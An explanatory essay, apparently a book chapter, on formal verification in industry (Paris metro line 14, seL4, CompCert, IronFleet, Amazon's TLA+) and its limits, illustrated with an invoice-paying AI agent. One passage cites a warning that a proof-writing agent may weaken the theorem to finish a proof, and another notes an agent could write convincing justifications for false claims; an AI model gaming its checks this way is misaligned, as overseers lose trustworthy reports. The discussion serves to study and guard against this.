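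Matra Transport (now part of Siemens), the supplier for line 14, wrote all the line's safety-critical software in B, as Behm, Benoit and colleagues (1999) describe in *Météor*. The developers refined abstract models until a translator could turn them into Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical work. Leuschel (2021), in *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry*, reports 110,000 lines of B and 86,000 lines of Ada, with 83% of the proofs done automatically. Bonvoisin reports 150,000 lines of Ada. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems*, a 2007 paper from the toolmaker ClearSy, gives that same figure for a different B program, the shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport, so one of the two sources may have confused the projects.

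The 2007 paper reports that nobody had found a bug in the line 14 software in on-site tests or nine years of service, and that it was still at version 1.0. Leuschel repeated this in 2021. The clean test results are more informative than the service record, because testers look for faults.

The railway proofs concern what engineers call vital software. Bonvoisin's diagram marks the limit a train must not pass as vital, and the point where it is supposed to stop as non-vital. The proofs are therefore mostly about keeping trains clear of each other, and much less about getting them to the station. This division is acceptable for railways because stopping the train is a safe response to almost any problem. The invoice agent has no such safe response, since it will miss the deadline if it stops when in doubt.

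B has since spread to many other lines. Leuschel, using ClearSy's figures, estimates that about 30% of radio-based train control systems worldwide use it, and that Alstom's product alone runs on more than 100 metro lines. Alstom and Siemens reuse their B models from one line to the next. Much of what changes is track data, such as the positions of platforms and signals. A proved program can still cause an accident if that data is wrong.

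Siemens therefore checks the data of each line against properties written in B. Romanovsky and Jones (2012), in *Final Assessment and Integration Results*, include results from several lines:

| Line | Properties checked | Found false |
|---|---|---|
| Algiers line 1 | 2,348 | 22 |
| São Paulo line 4 | 4,395 | 19 |
| Paris line 1 | 9,018 | 28 |
| Second shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport | 3,033 | 0 |

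A false property isn't always dangerous. Siemens investigated one group of failures in São Paulo and concluded that the problem was not critical. ProB, the tool behind these checks, had earlier passed a blind test on data for San Juan. Siemens had already found four errors in that data by hand but hadn't told ProB's developers. ProB reported the same four, which the developers at first suspected were due to a bug in the tool.

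RATP also tried B on interlocking, the equipment that stops signals and switches from setting up conflicting routes, but judged the method not fully adequate. The language was too far from what signalling engineers knew, and none of the suppliers built computerized interlockings with B. RATP used a graphical notation and a model checker for interlocking instead.

### Four companies try Event-B

In the EU-funded DEPLOY project, Bosch, Siemens, Space Systems Finland and SAP tried out Event-B over about four years. Romanovsky and Jones edited the final assessment, and company staff contributed frank accounts of what had gone wrong.

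Bosch used Event-B to model a cruise control and a system that switches the engine off at red lights. The second model led to 4,215 proof obligations. The tool proved all but 425 automatically, and 400 of those took a person less than a minute each. Bosch could express rules such as "cruise control switches off when the driver asks". But it found no practical way to model the feedback loop that compares the car's speed with the chosen speed and adjusts the engine, so the proofs could not show that the cruise control would do its main job of holding the chosen speed.

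Siemens already used B for software and wanted to prove the safety of a whole train control system. Its engineers soon decided that a proof that ignored equipment failures was pointless, because it would show only that the system is safe "provided nothing wrong happens". Once they added failures to the model, they could no longer prove some of the safety properties. A railway accepts such failures if they are improbable enough, so the engineers added a variable for probability. This worked in a single model but not across several levels of refinement.

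Space Systems Finland's first trial covered software for two instruments on BepiColombo, a mission to Mercury. Modelling exposed ambiguities in the requirements, and the company changed them. But most requirements stated what the software should do in a given situation, and the engineers found few interesting invariants to prove. They concluded that systems like this need more work on liveness.

Their next model, of a satellite's attitude control, had many invariants, and they proved only some of them because the rest required too much work. They then designed a protocol that keeps the operating modes of several units in step. ProB could check it for three modes and two units, but ran out of memory with three units. A second model checker ran for weeks and found no violation within the number of steps it could explore. By the end of DEPLOY, the company had no commercial project that used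 Event-B.

SAP hid Event-B from its developers. They drew business processes in a familiar notation, and software translated the drawings into formal models and generated tests from them. Seven development teams tried this after a two-hour workshop, and SAP decided to introduce it across a whole product area. However, SAP's researchers found it fairly easy to state that a detailed model refines an abstract one but usually very difficult to prove it. Each proof needed a lot of manual work to find hidden relationships between the two models, which are expressed in a gluing invariant.

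The data checks at Siemens and the test generation at SAP thus came closest to routine use, and neither requires a refinement proof. In *Lessons from DEPLOYment*, Mazzara, Jones and Iliasov (2012) similarly concluded from the Bosch pilots that a single formalism, even with a rigorous refinement method, is not a complete solution.

### A kernel, a compiler and two distributed services

seL4 is the core of an operating system. It controls which programs can use which memory and how they communicate. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported its verification in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). Their top-level specification describes what each call to the kernel does but leaves out how. A second description adds data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C code. Forward simulations link the three. The 2009 proof took the compiler, the hardware and some assembly code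 as given. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) removed the compiler from this list by extending the proof to the binary code that the processor runs.

Murray and colleagues (2013) also proved that seL4 can prevent one program's secrets from leaking to another. They first had to remove from the abstract specification any free choices that a program could observe, much as the company had to settle on a single payment date to keep its plans for suppliers secret.

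Boeing later put seL4 into an unmanned helicopter. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) reports that professional attackers who controlled one virtual machine on board could not break out of it. The theorem covers that kind of protection but not the flight software, and whether the helicopter flies where its operator wants depends on that software.

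CompCert is a compiler for C, and its top-level statement is about every program it might compile. Leroy (2009), in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler*, proved that

if a source program cannot go wrong and CompCert compiles it, then every observable behaviour of the compiled program is one that the source program allows.

"Go wrong" covers errors such as dividing by zero, after which the C standard allows any behavior. CompCert may also fail to compile a program, and the theorem applies only when compilation succeeds. Kästner and colleagues (2018) describe CompCert's use for the control software of emergency diesel generators in nuclear power plants.

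*IronFleet*, by Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, went further than either in one respect, because it includes liveness. The team built two services that each run on several computers. IronRSL keeps copies of a program on different machines so that it survives if some of them fail. Its specification requires the copies to produce the same outputs as one machine running the program alone. IronKV spreads a table of keys and values over many machines, and its specification is just the table. The proofs cover details down to the bytes of the network packets, but they assume that the Dafny compiler and Windows work correctly.

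When one IronKV machine hands part of the table to another, the data would be lost if the message went missing. Hawblitzel and colleagues therefore numbered the messages, made the sender repeat each one until the receiver acknowledged it, and proved that each message takes effect exactly once. The invoice agent's payment keys work in much the same way. However, Hawblitzel and colleagues wrote the code at both ends, so they could prove how the receiver behaves, whereas the company has to assume how its bank behaves.

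IronRSL's liveness proof shows that a client who keeps sending a request eventually gets a reply. The proof assumes that, from some time on, enough of the machines keep running at a minimum speed, messages between them and the client arrive within a fixed delay, and no machine has to handle too many packets at once. It also assumes that the clocks are roughly right and that no counter reaches its upper limit. At the protocol level, the liveness proof took 7,869 lines and the refinement proof took 3,379. IronKV's liveness proof is shorter, at 2,093 lines, but it only shows that messages between machines arrive, provided the network eventually delivers any message sent often enough.

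Both services worked the first time Hawblitzel and colleagues ran them, except for unverified parts such as the client program. Their evidence comes from laboratory tests on two or three machines, so it can't be compared with evidence from decades of operating trains.

The table gives approximate sizes in lines. For line 14, the B figure includes both the abstract models and their refinements.

| System | Statement at the top | Lowest level | Specification | Code | Proof |
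|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 14 | Required behaviour of the vital software | Ada | 110,000 (all B models) | 86,000 | 83% automatic |
| seL4 | Effect of each kernel call | C, later binary | 4,900 | 8,700 | 200,000 |
| CompCert | Compiled program does only what the source allows | Assembly code | 4,200 | 5,900 | 32,000 |
| IronFleet (both services) | Many machines act like one | Dafny code, down to packets | 1,400 | 5,100 | 39,000 |

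IronFleet's main specifications are short, at 85 lines for IronRSL and 34 for IronKV. Most of the other 1,281 lines of specification describe the network interface, the liveness conditions and shared definitions. Anyone who wants to know what the theorems mean has to read those too.

### Checking designs at Amazon

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, mostly applies formal methods to designs rather than code. Since 2011 its engineers have described parts of their systems in TLA+, Leslie Lamport's specification language, and run a model checker on the result. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) lists specifications of about 100 to 940 lines. In the database DynamoDB, the checker found three bugs, and the shortest way to trigger one of them was a sequence of 35 steps that few testers would try. Engineers also use the models to check whether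 an aggressive optimization is safe before they build it.

Newcombe and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the code implements the checked design. Even for the design, the checker tests only the properties that engineers tell it to check. It missed a liveness bug in one data structure because nobody had told it to check liveness. Newcombe and colleagues also warn that TLA+ handles some failures badly, such as when a brief slowdown causes clients to time out and resend their requests, which adds to the load and slows the service further. Each retry is correct, and a proof that no invoice is paid twice would still hold, even though hardly any invoices would get paid for a while.

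Schwiderski-Grosche (2023) reports dozens of TLA+ projects at the company over more than ten years. Brooker and Desai (2025), in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, describe a broader mix of methods. Many teams now write models in P, a state-machine language that is closer to ordinary programming. They also run tests with random inputs and deliberate faults. Another tool compares the logs of running services with the P models, which partly checks whether the code matches the model, but only for runs that have already happened. Amazon reserves full proofs for a few components, such as the one that decides who may access what.

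### The record of goal decomposition

The successes above start from a specification. There is much less evidence for the earlier step of deriving each agent's specification from a goal in the world. Van Lamsweerde's 2004 paper on taking goal-oriented methods from research to practice describes industrial projects that used KAOS with a graphical tool. These projects mainly produced goal graphs and requirements documents, and made little use of the temporal logic. The method's inventors carried out the ambulance service and mine pump studies as exercises. No company appears to have proved a goal tree complete, built the system and then published how often the goal held.

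Bosch came close to this step in DEPLOY. Its engineers found the gap between the written requirements and Event-B too wide to cross at once, so they added an intermediate step using Jackson's problem frames, which relate requirements to parts of the world. For the cruise control, this cut the number of requirements by more than 40%. The engineers considered the shorter list more coherent and easier to understand, but nobody proved that a system meeting those requirements would do what drivers want.

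Railways provide better evidence, though the method used there has a different name. From 2010 to 2012, ClearSy used Event-B to analyse a new control system for line 7 of the New York subway. The top-level properties were that trains must not collide, derail or go too fast. The analysis had to show that the trackside and onboard equipment together ensure these properties, which is the kind of argument a KAOS tree represents. Leuschel reports that ClearSy proved the properties and that similar analyses followed on other lines.

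RATP wanted such an analysis for Octys, a standard that lets equipment from different suppliers work together. Some of its safety constraints were supported only by expert review because the suppliers kept the reasons for them secret. RATP worried that a future supplier might misread these constraints, so it started a project to derive them in Event-B. Bonvoisin's long-term plan is to derive requirements on each subsystem from the hazards, then prove that the software meets them. In 2017, after 25 years of using formal methods, he still called the complete version RATP's "Holy Grail".

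All of these railway goals are safety properties. None of the analyses tried to show that passengers arrive on time.

### How much the reports can prove

Organizations have little reason to write about a method they tried and dropped. The DEPLOY companies were an exception because the project included a final assessment. Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues reviewed 62 industrial projects from 25 years and listed moving from a first use to a second among the remaining challenges. They also found that companies needed more evidence to help them choose a method. Even in railways, where European standards highly recommend formal methods for the most critical software, ter Beek, Fantechi and Gnesi note in *Formal Methods for Industrial Critical Systems* that the methods are not widely used.

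Reports of success usually come from people who built the system or sell the tool. ClearSy sells Atelier B, the tool behind line 14, and in 2024 its *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* credited the B method with more than 25 years of reliability. That may be right, but there is no otherwise identical line with conventional software to compare it with. Some of the credit probably belongs to RATP, a demanding customer, and to the developers, who knew that lives depended on their code.

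The SACEM modelling found 20 unsafe scenarios in existing code, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison, but we don't know how many of them another careful review would have caught. A report on an Intel processor design, reproduced in Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA+*, comes closer to a comparison between projects. Engineers had checked the design with TLA+ before writing the detailed hardware description, and it had the lowest ratio of bugs per line even though it was new. That ratio is suggestive at best, because a team that volunteers for formal methods may be more careful to begin with. One design bug in the areas the engineers had checked did reach the finished chips, because they had accepted an unfounded domain assumption that a piece of logic would never interact with certain protocols.

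### What the successes share, and what agents lack

The top-level specifications in the successful proofs are narrow and change slowly. C programs written years ago still mean the same thing, and the basic behaviour required of a key-value store stays the same. The owner therefore has years to recover the cost of a proof. An office agent may get a new goal every few minutes and achieve it before anyone could write the specification.

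The environments are also unusually well controlled. Metro trains run on their own tracks, and IronFleet's network may lose or repeat packets but not forge them. The proofs were incomplete where the environment was harder to describe, as with the cruise control. An agent that books travel or pays suppliers depends on websites and banks whose behaviour can change without notice.

Finally, these projects had funders who insisted on proof. RATP asked for formal methods when it invited bids, and it rechecks its suppliers' work itself. Amazon pays for models because a design fault in a storage service could affect many customers at once. Few users would pay for similar checks on one month's invoices.

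CompCert avoids part of the problem because its theorem covers in advance all the programs its users compile, so they don't have to prove anything themselves. The planning programs of Stein and colleagues work the same way. A company could likewise prove a payment routine once and let agents call it for any invoice. When a railway line reuses the same program, Siemens doesn't repeat the software proof, but it does check the line's data against the proof's assumptions. For the payment routine, the same precaution would mean checking before each run that no two invoices share a payment key and that the bank still keeps its keys long enough.

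This works only for goals that someone foresaw. CompCert can handle new programs because Leroy gave a large part of C a precise meaning. An instruction like "Sort out the problem with this supplier" has no such meaning, and the agent can't use a theorem about the payment routine to decide whether it should pay.

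## What stays outside the proof

A proof about a payment routine does not show, for example, whether the company owes the money or whether the bank keeps its keys long enough. Critics have argued since the 1970s that gaps like these make program proofs nearly worthless. Defenders reply that a proof still helps because it leaves fewer places where a fault could be. Two groups of researchers searched verified software for faults and published their results in 2011 and 2017, and their findings are relevant to both claims.

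### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, described how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. After a proof is published, other mathematicians look for mistakes, restate the argument in their own terms, generalize it and use it in their work, and their confidence grows if the theorem holds up. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw.

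De Millo and colleagues argued that program proofs can't go through this process. They imagined someone feeding a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and getting back a 20,000-line proof, most of it routine substitution. Nobody would read it or tell a colleague about it, so people could only take it on faith. They also doubted that proofs of small algorithms would ever add up to a proof of a large system, because real programs are full of special cases and their specifications keep changing. The French national railway's payroll, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. They noted that nobody had yet verified a commercial program that prints real cheques.

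They also predicted that an automatic verifier would never report success on a real-life program, but the proofs of seL4 and CompCert show this was too pessimistic. McCarthy (1985), who had proposed computer-checked proofs in 1962, defended the idea against them. A computer can check a proof that nobody wants to read. A developer can also finish debugging a proof, whereas no practical number of test runs settles whether a program is correct. But a mathematician who reads a proof may notice that the theorem is not the one people need, which a proof checker can't do.

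Two of their other objections have held up better. The first is that requirements start out informal and programs are formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal. Zave and Jackson accept this in their account of requirements and try to make the step explicit. The second is that comparing a program with its specification is informative only if people derived the two independently. In practice, when a proof fails, developers often adjust one to fit the other.

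This loss of independence is worse when a language model writes the plan, the specification and the proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn in *The proof is in the spec* that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of finding the bug. They work for a company that sells verification. In the retry example, weakening the gluing invariant would let such an agent finish its proof without fixing the double payment.

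De Millo and colleagues also feared a "Titanic effect", in which designers who are sure a system can't fail remove its protections against failure. They quoted the designers of Euclid, a programming language made for verification, who had left out special provisions for handling errors because they expected people to verify every Euclid program. Leslie Lamport, in a note on his own reply, *Letter to the Editor*, credits their paper with excellent observations but complains that it offered readers a choice between engineers who ignore verification completely and its most naive supporters.

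### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, radar at an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland detected the rising moon, and the station reported it as a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time, and nobody fired back.

Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof would probably not have prevented this false alarm. Every program works from a model, a simplified description of the part of the world it deals with. A proof relates the program to the model, but no theory covers the relation between the model and the world. The designers at Thule hadn't thought of the moon, so a specification based on their model would have omitted it too. The program could have met that specification and still raised the alarm.

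Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to speak of "relative consistency" instead of correctness. He gives the example of a program that must find two numbers whose product is a given number. For 14, it returns 1 and 14, which the specification allows but its author did not intend. If the author then rules out 1, the program can return −1 and −14.

Adding conditions does not solve the problem in general. Smith imagines ordering refrigerators from a supplier under a contract that specifies the temperature, power consumption, cost and volume. A machine that meets all of these conditions might still weigh over a ton or fling things across the kitchen when someone opens the door. But a good refrigerator violates the temperature condition if somebody unplugs it. The invoice goal is too loose and too strict in the same way. An agent could satisfy it by taking out an expensive loan whenever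 the account runs low, while a sensible agent would violate it if a court froze the account.

Smith points out that simulations have the same limit as proofs, because the simulated world is built from the model. If the company tests its agent against a simulated bank, the simulation will contain any mistake the company made about the real one. He puts more trust in experience in the real setting, with enough time for people to notice errors and recover from them. This creates a dilemma for designers, because it is hard to prove anything about a system in which people can intervene, but people recognized the false alarm at Thule.

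### Proofs and physical machines

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, made the broader claim that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance. A deductive proof can establish facts about an algorithm because an algorithm is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a physical process, and Fetzer held that no deduction can establish how a physical process will turn out. For the invoice agent, the proof might establish that an instruction adds *i* to the set *paid*, but a faulty memory chip could still lose the entry.

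Some replies to Fetzer missed the point. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, takes Fetzer to have claimed that program verification is impossible. Ladkin replies that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification allows any behavior, the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim that nobody can verify any program, but it doesn't help a company that wants to know what its computer will do.

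*Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that published Fetzer's article, objected that an absolute guarantee had never been the aim. Paulson (2025) develops a similar reply in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. People prove theorems about models of the world, use them to make predictions, and check the predictions. Newton's laws fail for electrons but were accurate enough to land people on the moon. No number of successful checks guarantees that a model will still hold tomorrow, but that is true of physics as well as computing.

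A proof shows that the agent's plan achieves its goal if certain assumptions hold, so if the goal isn't achieved, at least one of those assumptions must be false. Suppose a supplier receives 800 euros for a 400-euro invoice even though the company has a valid proof that this can't happen. The company can then check whether the bank deleted a key, whether a colleague also paid, and whether the agent was running the code that the proof covers. It doesn't need to search every path through the agent's logic.

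Fetzer's argument is compatible with this conditional. But the conditional narrows the search only if the list of assumptions is complete and the proof checker works. People can look for faults in verified systems to investigate how often these conditions are met.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet's replication service, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several computers and have machine-checked proofs. The team read the code and documentation, guessed which assumptions might be false, and tested their guesses. One of their tools duplicated and reordered network packets and made disk operations fail. They also checked whether bugs found in one system appeared in the others, and reported their findings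 to the developers, who confirmed or fixed nearly all of them.

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the layer that connects the proved code to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. They found none in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, even though they had looked specifically for protocol bugs during more than eight months of work.

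Many of the bugs in the connecting layer came from simple misunderstandings. Verdi's developers assumed that reading from a network connection always returns a whole request, so the server crashed when a read returned only part of one. Verdi saved its state to disk every 1,000 events but deleted the old copy before the new one was safe, so a crash in between lost data. A user could also insert a second command by putting a line break inside the first. An agent that copies text from a supplier's invoice into a payment order needs protection against commands inserted in the same way.

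One of these bugs affected code that Verdi's tools had generated from a proved function. The function lists the requests that a slow computer has missed. It computes the right list, but when a computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the server ran out of stack memory and crashed. The crash did not contradict the theorem, because the proof did not cover memory use.

Nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting layer made servers crash or hang, and neither Verdi's nor Chapar's developers had tried to prove liveness. IronFleet, which has the least unproved code of the three systems, had none of the eleven bugs. Comparing three systems doesn't provide much evidence, but the result fits the defenders' claim that extending a proof leaves fewer places for faults.

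IronFleet's bugs were in its specification and tools. Replication services normally execute each client's request exactly once, even if the client resends it. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues switched off the check for repeated requests by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that it wasn't a bug by their definition, because the specification never guaranteed exactly-once execution. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. A company that relied on the word "verified" without reading the specification could have processed the same payment twice.

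The worst tool bug was in the program that ran IronFleet's verifier. If the underlying prover crashed, this program reported success, even for a file that asserted a contradiction. The prover did crash on some computers because the download combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. The core that reasons about proofs was not at fault, but this was still the kind of verifier failure that De Millo and colleagues set aside when they imagined a programmer receiving the message "VERIFIED".

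Fonseca and colleagues attribute the pattern to redundancy. A single mistake is enough to cause a bug in unproved code, but a proved component can violate a proved property only if the developers make a mistake in the code and a matching one in the specification or tools.

Fonseca and colleagues also sampled 555 bug reports from one year for four unverified systems in wide use. Twelve concerned the protocols, and every system had at least one of these. So experienced developers do make the kinds of faults that the proofs excluded. But those twelve were only about 2% of the sample, while 390 bugs were in storage and management tools. The verified prototypes have few such features, and the researchers caution against comparing the total numbers of bugs. Jones (2017) objected on a mailing list that verification should be compared with other techniques given the same resources. The study did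 not make this comparison.

### Random programs for eleven compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, used a more automatic method. Their program Csmith writes random C programs, each of which prints a number summarizing its final state. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the others, that compiler was almost certainly wrong. This works only if each program has one correct result, so Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of operation that make a C program meaningless under the language standard and keeps the result from depending on choices the standard leaves to the compiler.

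"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. In CompCert, a formally verified compiler, the testing found six silent mistranslations, all in the part that reads C source code, which the proof did not yet cover. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of that part.

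Two more CompCert bugs came from its formal description of the PowerPC processor. The description omitted the rule that a certain number must fit in 16 bits, so CompCert generated instructions that the processor doesn't have. The assembler, the next program in the chain, caught the error. CompCert also had a handful of crashes, which its theorem doesn't rule out.

By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert with Csmith, and its latest development version was the only compiler in which they could find no mistranslation. The other compilers all had bugs in the middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. In CompCert those stages are proved correct, and Csmith found no bugs there. Forty years after the attack on verification, a post on Lipton's blog, *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), discussed this result under the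 heading "Formal Methods as Bugscreen".

| Where the fault was | Three distributed systems | CompCert (mistranslations and invalid code) |
|---|---|---|
| Proved part, violating a proved property | 0 | 0 |
| Code or software around the proof | 11 | 6 |
| Specification or formal model | 2 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | not examined |

### What the audits could not find

A search for bugs can't show that none are left. Csmith's test programs contained no strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, so Csmith could not find mistakes in how a compiler handles them. If all the compilers had made the same mistake, comparing their outputs would have missed it, though Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers print the same wrong answer. Fonseca and colleagues left the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier out of their search.

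Both audits were also poorly suited to finding a specification that requires the wrong thing. Nancy Leveson, in a column quoted by egdaylight, writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Only 2 of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems were in specifications, but this doesn't contradict her claim, because the auditors were looking for departures from what a C compiler or a replication service should do, which others had already defined. Nobody has written a standard for what a particular company wants from its invoice agent. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, adds that a better programming language is of limited help here, because whether a specification serves its purpose usually depends on the outside world.

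Fonseca and colleagues found an easy way to detect some gaps in a specification. Their tool disables pieces of the code at random and repeats the verification. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing something. Finding the gap in IronFleet's specification took between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average, depending on which function the tool altered. For the invoice agent, one could delete the payment key from the plan and check that the proof fails.

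In all four systems, the proof covers the code or the compiler that runs. When a language model writes a formal description of existing code and the proof is about that description, there may be nothing to connect the description to the code. Tolmach and Klaus recount that researchers asked Claude for a formal description of one system's coordination protocol and received essentially the textbook version, which had little to do with the actual code. They recommend a translator that follows fixed rules, because correcting one rule corrects every translation that uses it. A check that takes less work, similar to Yang's method, is to run the formal description and the real program on the same random inputs and compare the results.

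### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed applying this kind of proof to powerful AI systems in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024). In their framework, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. The guarantee holds relative to the world model, so it has the familiar form in which *K* and *S* together imply *R*.

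The strongest argument for the proposal is that the world model doesn't have to be exact. A model in which the bank takes from 1 to 9 days is correct if the true time is in that range, and a plan proved for the whole range works for any time in it. People can also argue about an explicit world model line by line, which they can't do with the billions of numbers inside a language model.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can build adequate world models for the threats that matter. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules. A proof that an AI system won't help to cause an epidemic would need a model of how viruses behave in human bodies and how people react to an outbreak. If the model allows a wide enough range of outcomes to be safe, the proof will probably fail, and justifying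 a narrower range takes evidence that biologists may not have.

A reply posted under Dickson's essay cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known physical laws completely describe everything in ordinary human experience. Even if he is right, those laws alone don't provide a usable world model. One would also need to know the state of every relevant particle and calculate what follows, and nobody can predict a treasurer's decisions that way.

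A better argument in the same reply is that people can design systems to be verifiable. Jackson and Zave's turnstile is a small example. It is damped, so the software designer doesn't need a theory of how fast visitors can push. Similarly, the maker of a DNA synthesis machine could prove that its software accepts only orders with a valid permit, though biologists would still have to determine whether the permitted sequences are harmless. The proposal is therefore most promising where harm can occur only through a few devices that people control, and much less so where an AI system can do damage just by talking to people.

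Progress since 2024 has mostly helped with the verifier. Tolmach and Klaus observe that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. This is roughly what one would expect from Dickson's argument, although it doesn't show that the bottleneck is permanent.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme, originally led by Dalrymple, to pursue these ideas. Nora Ammann, the current director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised thesis for the programme, that the original plan from early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could bring real economic benefits in safety-critical fields. Longterm Wiki (2026) reports that in November 2025 ARIA dropped the planned second phases of the machine learning track (£18 million) and the applications track (£8.4 million). It also reports that ARIA widened its work on mathematical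 tools and added verified firewalls for critical infrastructure, because AI was advancing faster than the original timeline had assumed. The site's own fact check only partly confirmed this entry.

The programme is still running, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists its funding as open. ARIA accepts proposals at any time, reviews them quarterly and expects to support a small number. If the report about the tracks is right, the programme has moved towards software, where adequate models are easier to build, and dropped the planned applications that would have tested world models in practice.

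### Recording the informal part

Engineers who have to justify a system that they can't fully prove often write an *assurance case*. This is a structured argument that starts with a claim about the system, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. It resembles a goal tree, but the evidence can include test results, contracts and expert judgement as well as proofs. For the invoice agent, the main claim might be that every approved invoice gets paid exactly once within 30 days. The case could support it with these smaller claims:

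- The formula expresses what the company wants. Two people from the finance department compared it with 20 unusual invoices, including a bill that a supplier had sent twice.
- The plan meets the formula under the listed assumptions. The evidence is the proof, together with the version of the checker that accepted it.
- The bank recognizes repeated orders. Its terms promise to keep keys for 90 days, and the company tests this each month by sending a one-cent order twice.
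- The agent runs the code that the proof covers. A program compares the two before each run.

Only the second claim has a formal proof, but someone who doubts the main claim can see what it depends on and whom to ask. The case should also record known objections. If nobody has tested what happens when two copies of an order reach the bank at the same time, the case should say so.

*'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (Matsakis, 2026) describes a lightweight version for code written by AI agents. Some requirements, such as displaying a warning prominently, are hard to express as formulas. For these, the agent writes an evidence file that explains why the code meets the requirement and lists every input it relied on. An automatic test checks that the file exists and that the listed inputs are still accurate. If an input changes, the test fails and the agent has to reconsider.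 The company could list the bank's terms as an input, so that the agent would have to recheck the 90 days if the terms changed.

The automatic test can't determine whether the explanation is good. An agent, or a manager who wants the project to go ahead, may write a convincing justification for a false claim. Matsakis suggests having other agents recheck the reasoning later. For payments, at least one reviewer should have nothing to lose by rejecting the case.

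| What stays informal | How the invoice agent could fail | What reduces the risk | What the assurance case records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | It pays one debt twice because the supplier sent two invoices | Review with unusual cases; deliberately faulty plans that the proof should reject | Who reviewed the specification, which cases they tried and what they decided |
| Domain assumptions | The account is empty on the last possible day | A balance alarm; earlier internal deadlines | The evidence for each assumption and who responds if it fails |
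| Behaviour of tools and other people | The bank deletes keys too early, or a colleague pays by hand | Tests against the real bank; withdrawing other people's access | The bank's terms, the latest test results and the date of the next check |
| Match between model and code | The model reuses payment keys but the code creates new ones | A proof about the code itself; rule-based translation; running both on the same random inputs | Which versions were compared, how, and any differences |
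| Proof checker | It crashes and another program reports success | A false theorem that it must reject; a second, independent checker | The version of each checker and the result for the false theorem |

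## What specification and proof cost

Each row of an assurance case takes somebody's time. For the invoice agent, people who know what the company wants have to write the specification. Finding the proof used to require specialists in a proof assistant, and now often requires a language model and a budget for running it. When the company or the bank changes its rules, the specification and proof have to be updated, which requires some of the same people and resources for as long as the agent is in use.

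### A proof written by hand

The best-known figures come from seL4, an operating system kernel whose C code has been verified against its specification. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, estimates that design, documentation, implementation and verification took about 25 person-years in total. The group counts about 12 of those as verification of the kernel itself. Most of the rest went into tools, proof libraries and a formal model of C, which later projects could reuse. The group thinks it could repeat the whole job in less than 10 person-years.

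The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C, so 25 person-years works out at about one person-year for every 350 lines. If a person-year costs 200,000 dollars, the total is 5 million dollars. The usual comparison is with security certification. Trustworthy Systems cites a rule of thumb of 1,000 dollars per line for the sixth of seven levels in the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. At that rate, certifying seL4 would have cost 8.7 million dollars and provided less assurance.

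Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, estimated in 2016 that verified software still cost two to three times as much as software with little assurance (*verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, on his blog microkerneldude). He attributed the difference to manual work. seL4's correctness proof alone had more than 20 lines for each line of C, and people had written almost all of them. He thought the cost could be reduced by writing fewer lines of proof for each line of code or by having machines write the proof.

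Researchers often compare projects by this ratio of proof to code. Heiser criticizes this practice in *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025), using a table from a peer-reviewed paper as his example. The table seems to show that newer systems need only a quarter to a third as many lines of proof per line of code as seL4 did. But many of the newer systems use automatic provers, which find most of the argument and need only hints from the user. A one-line hint may take a day to think of, while twenty lines of routine proof may take ten minutes.

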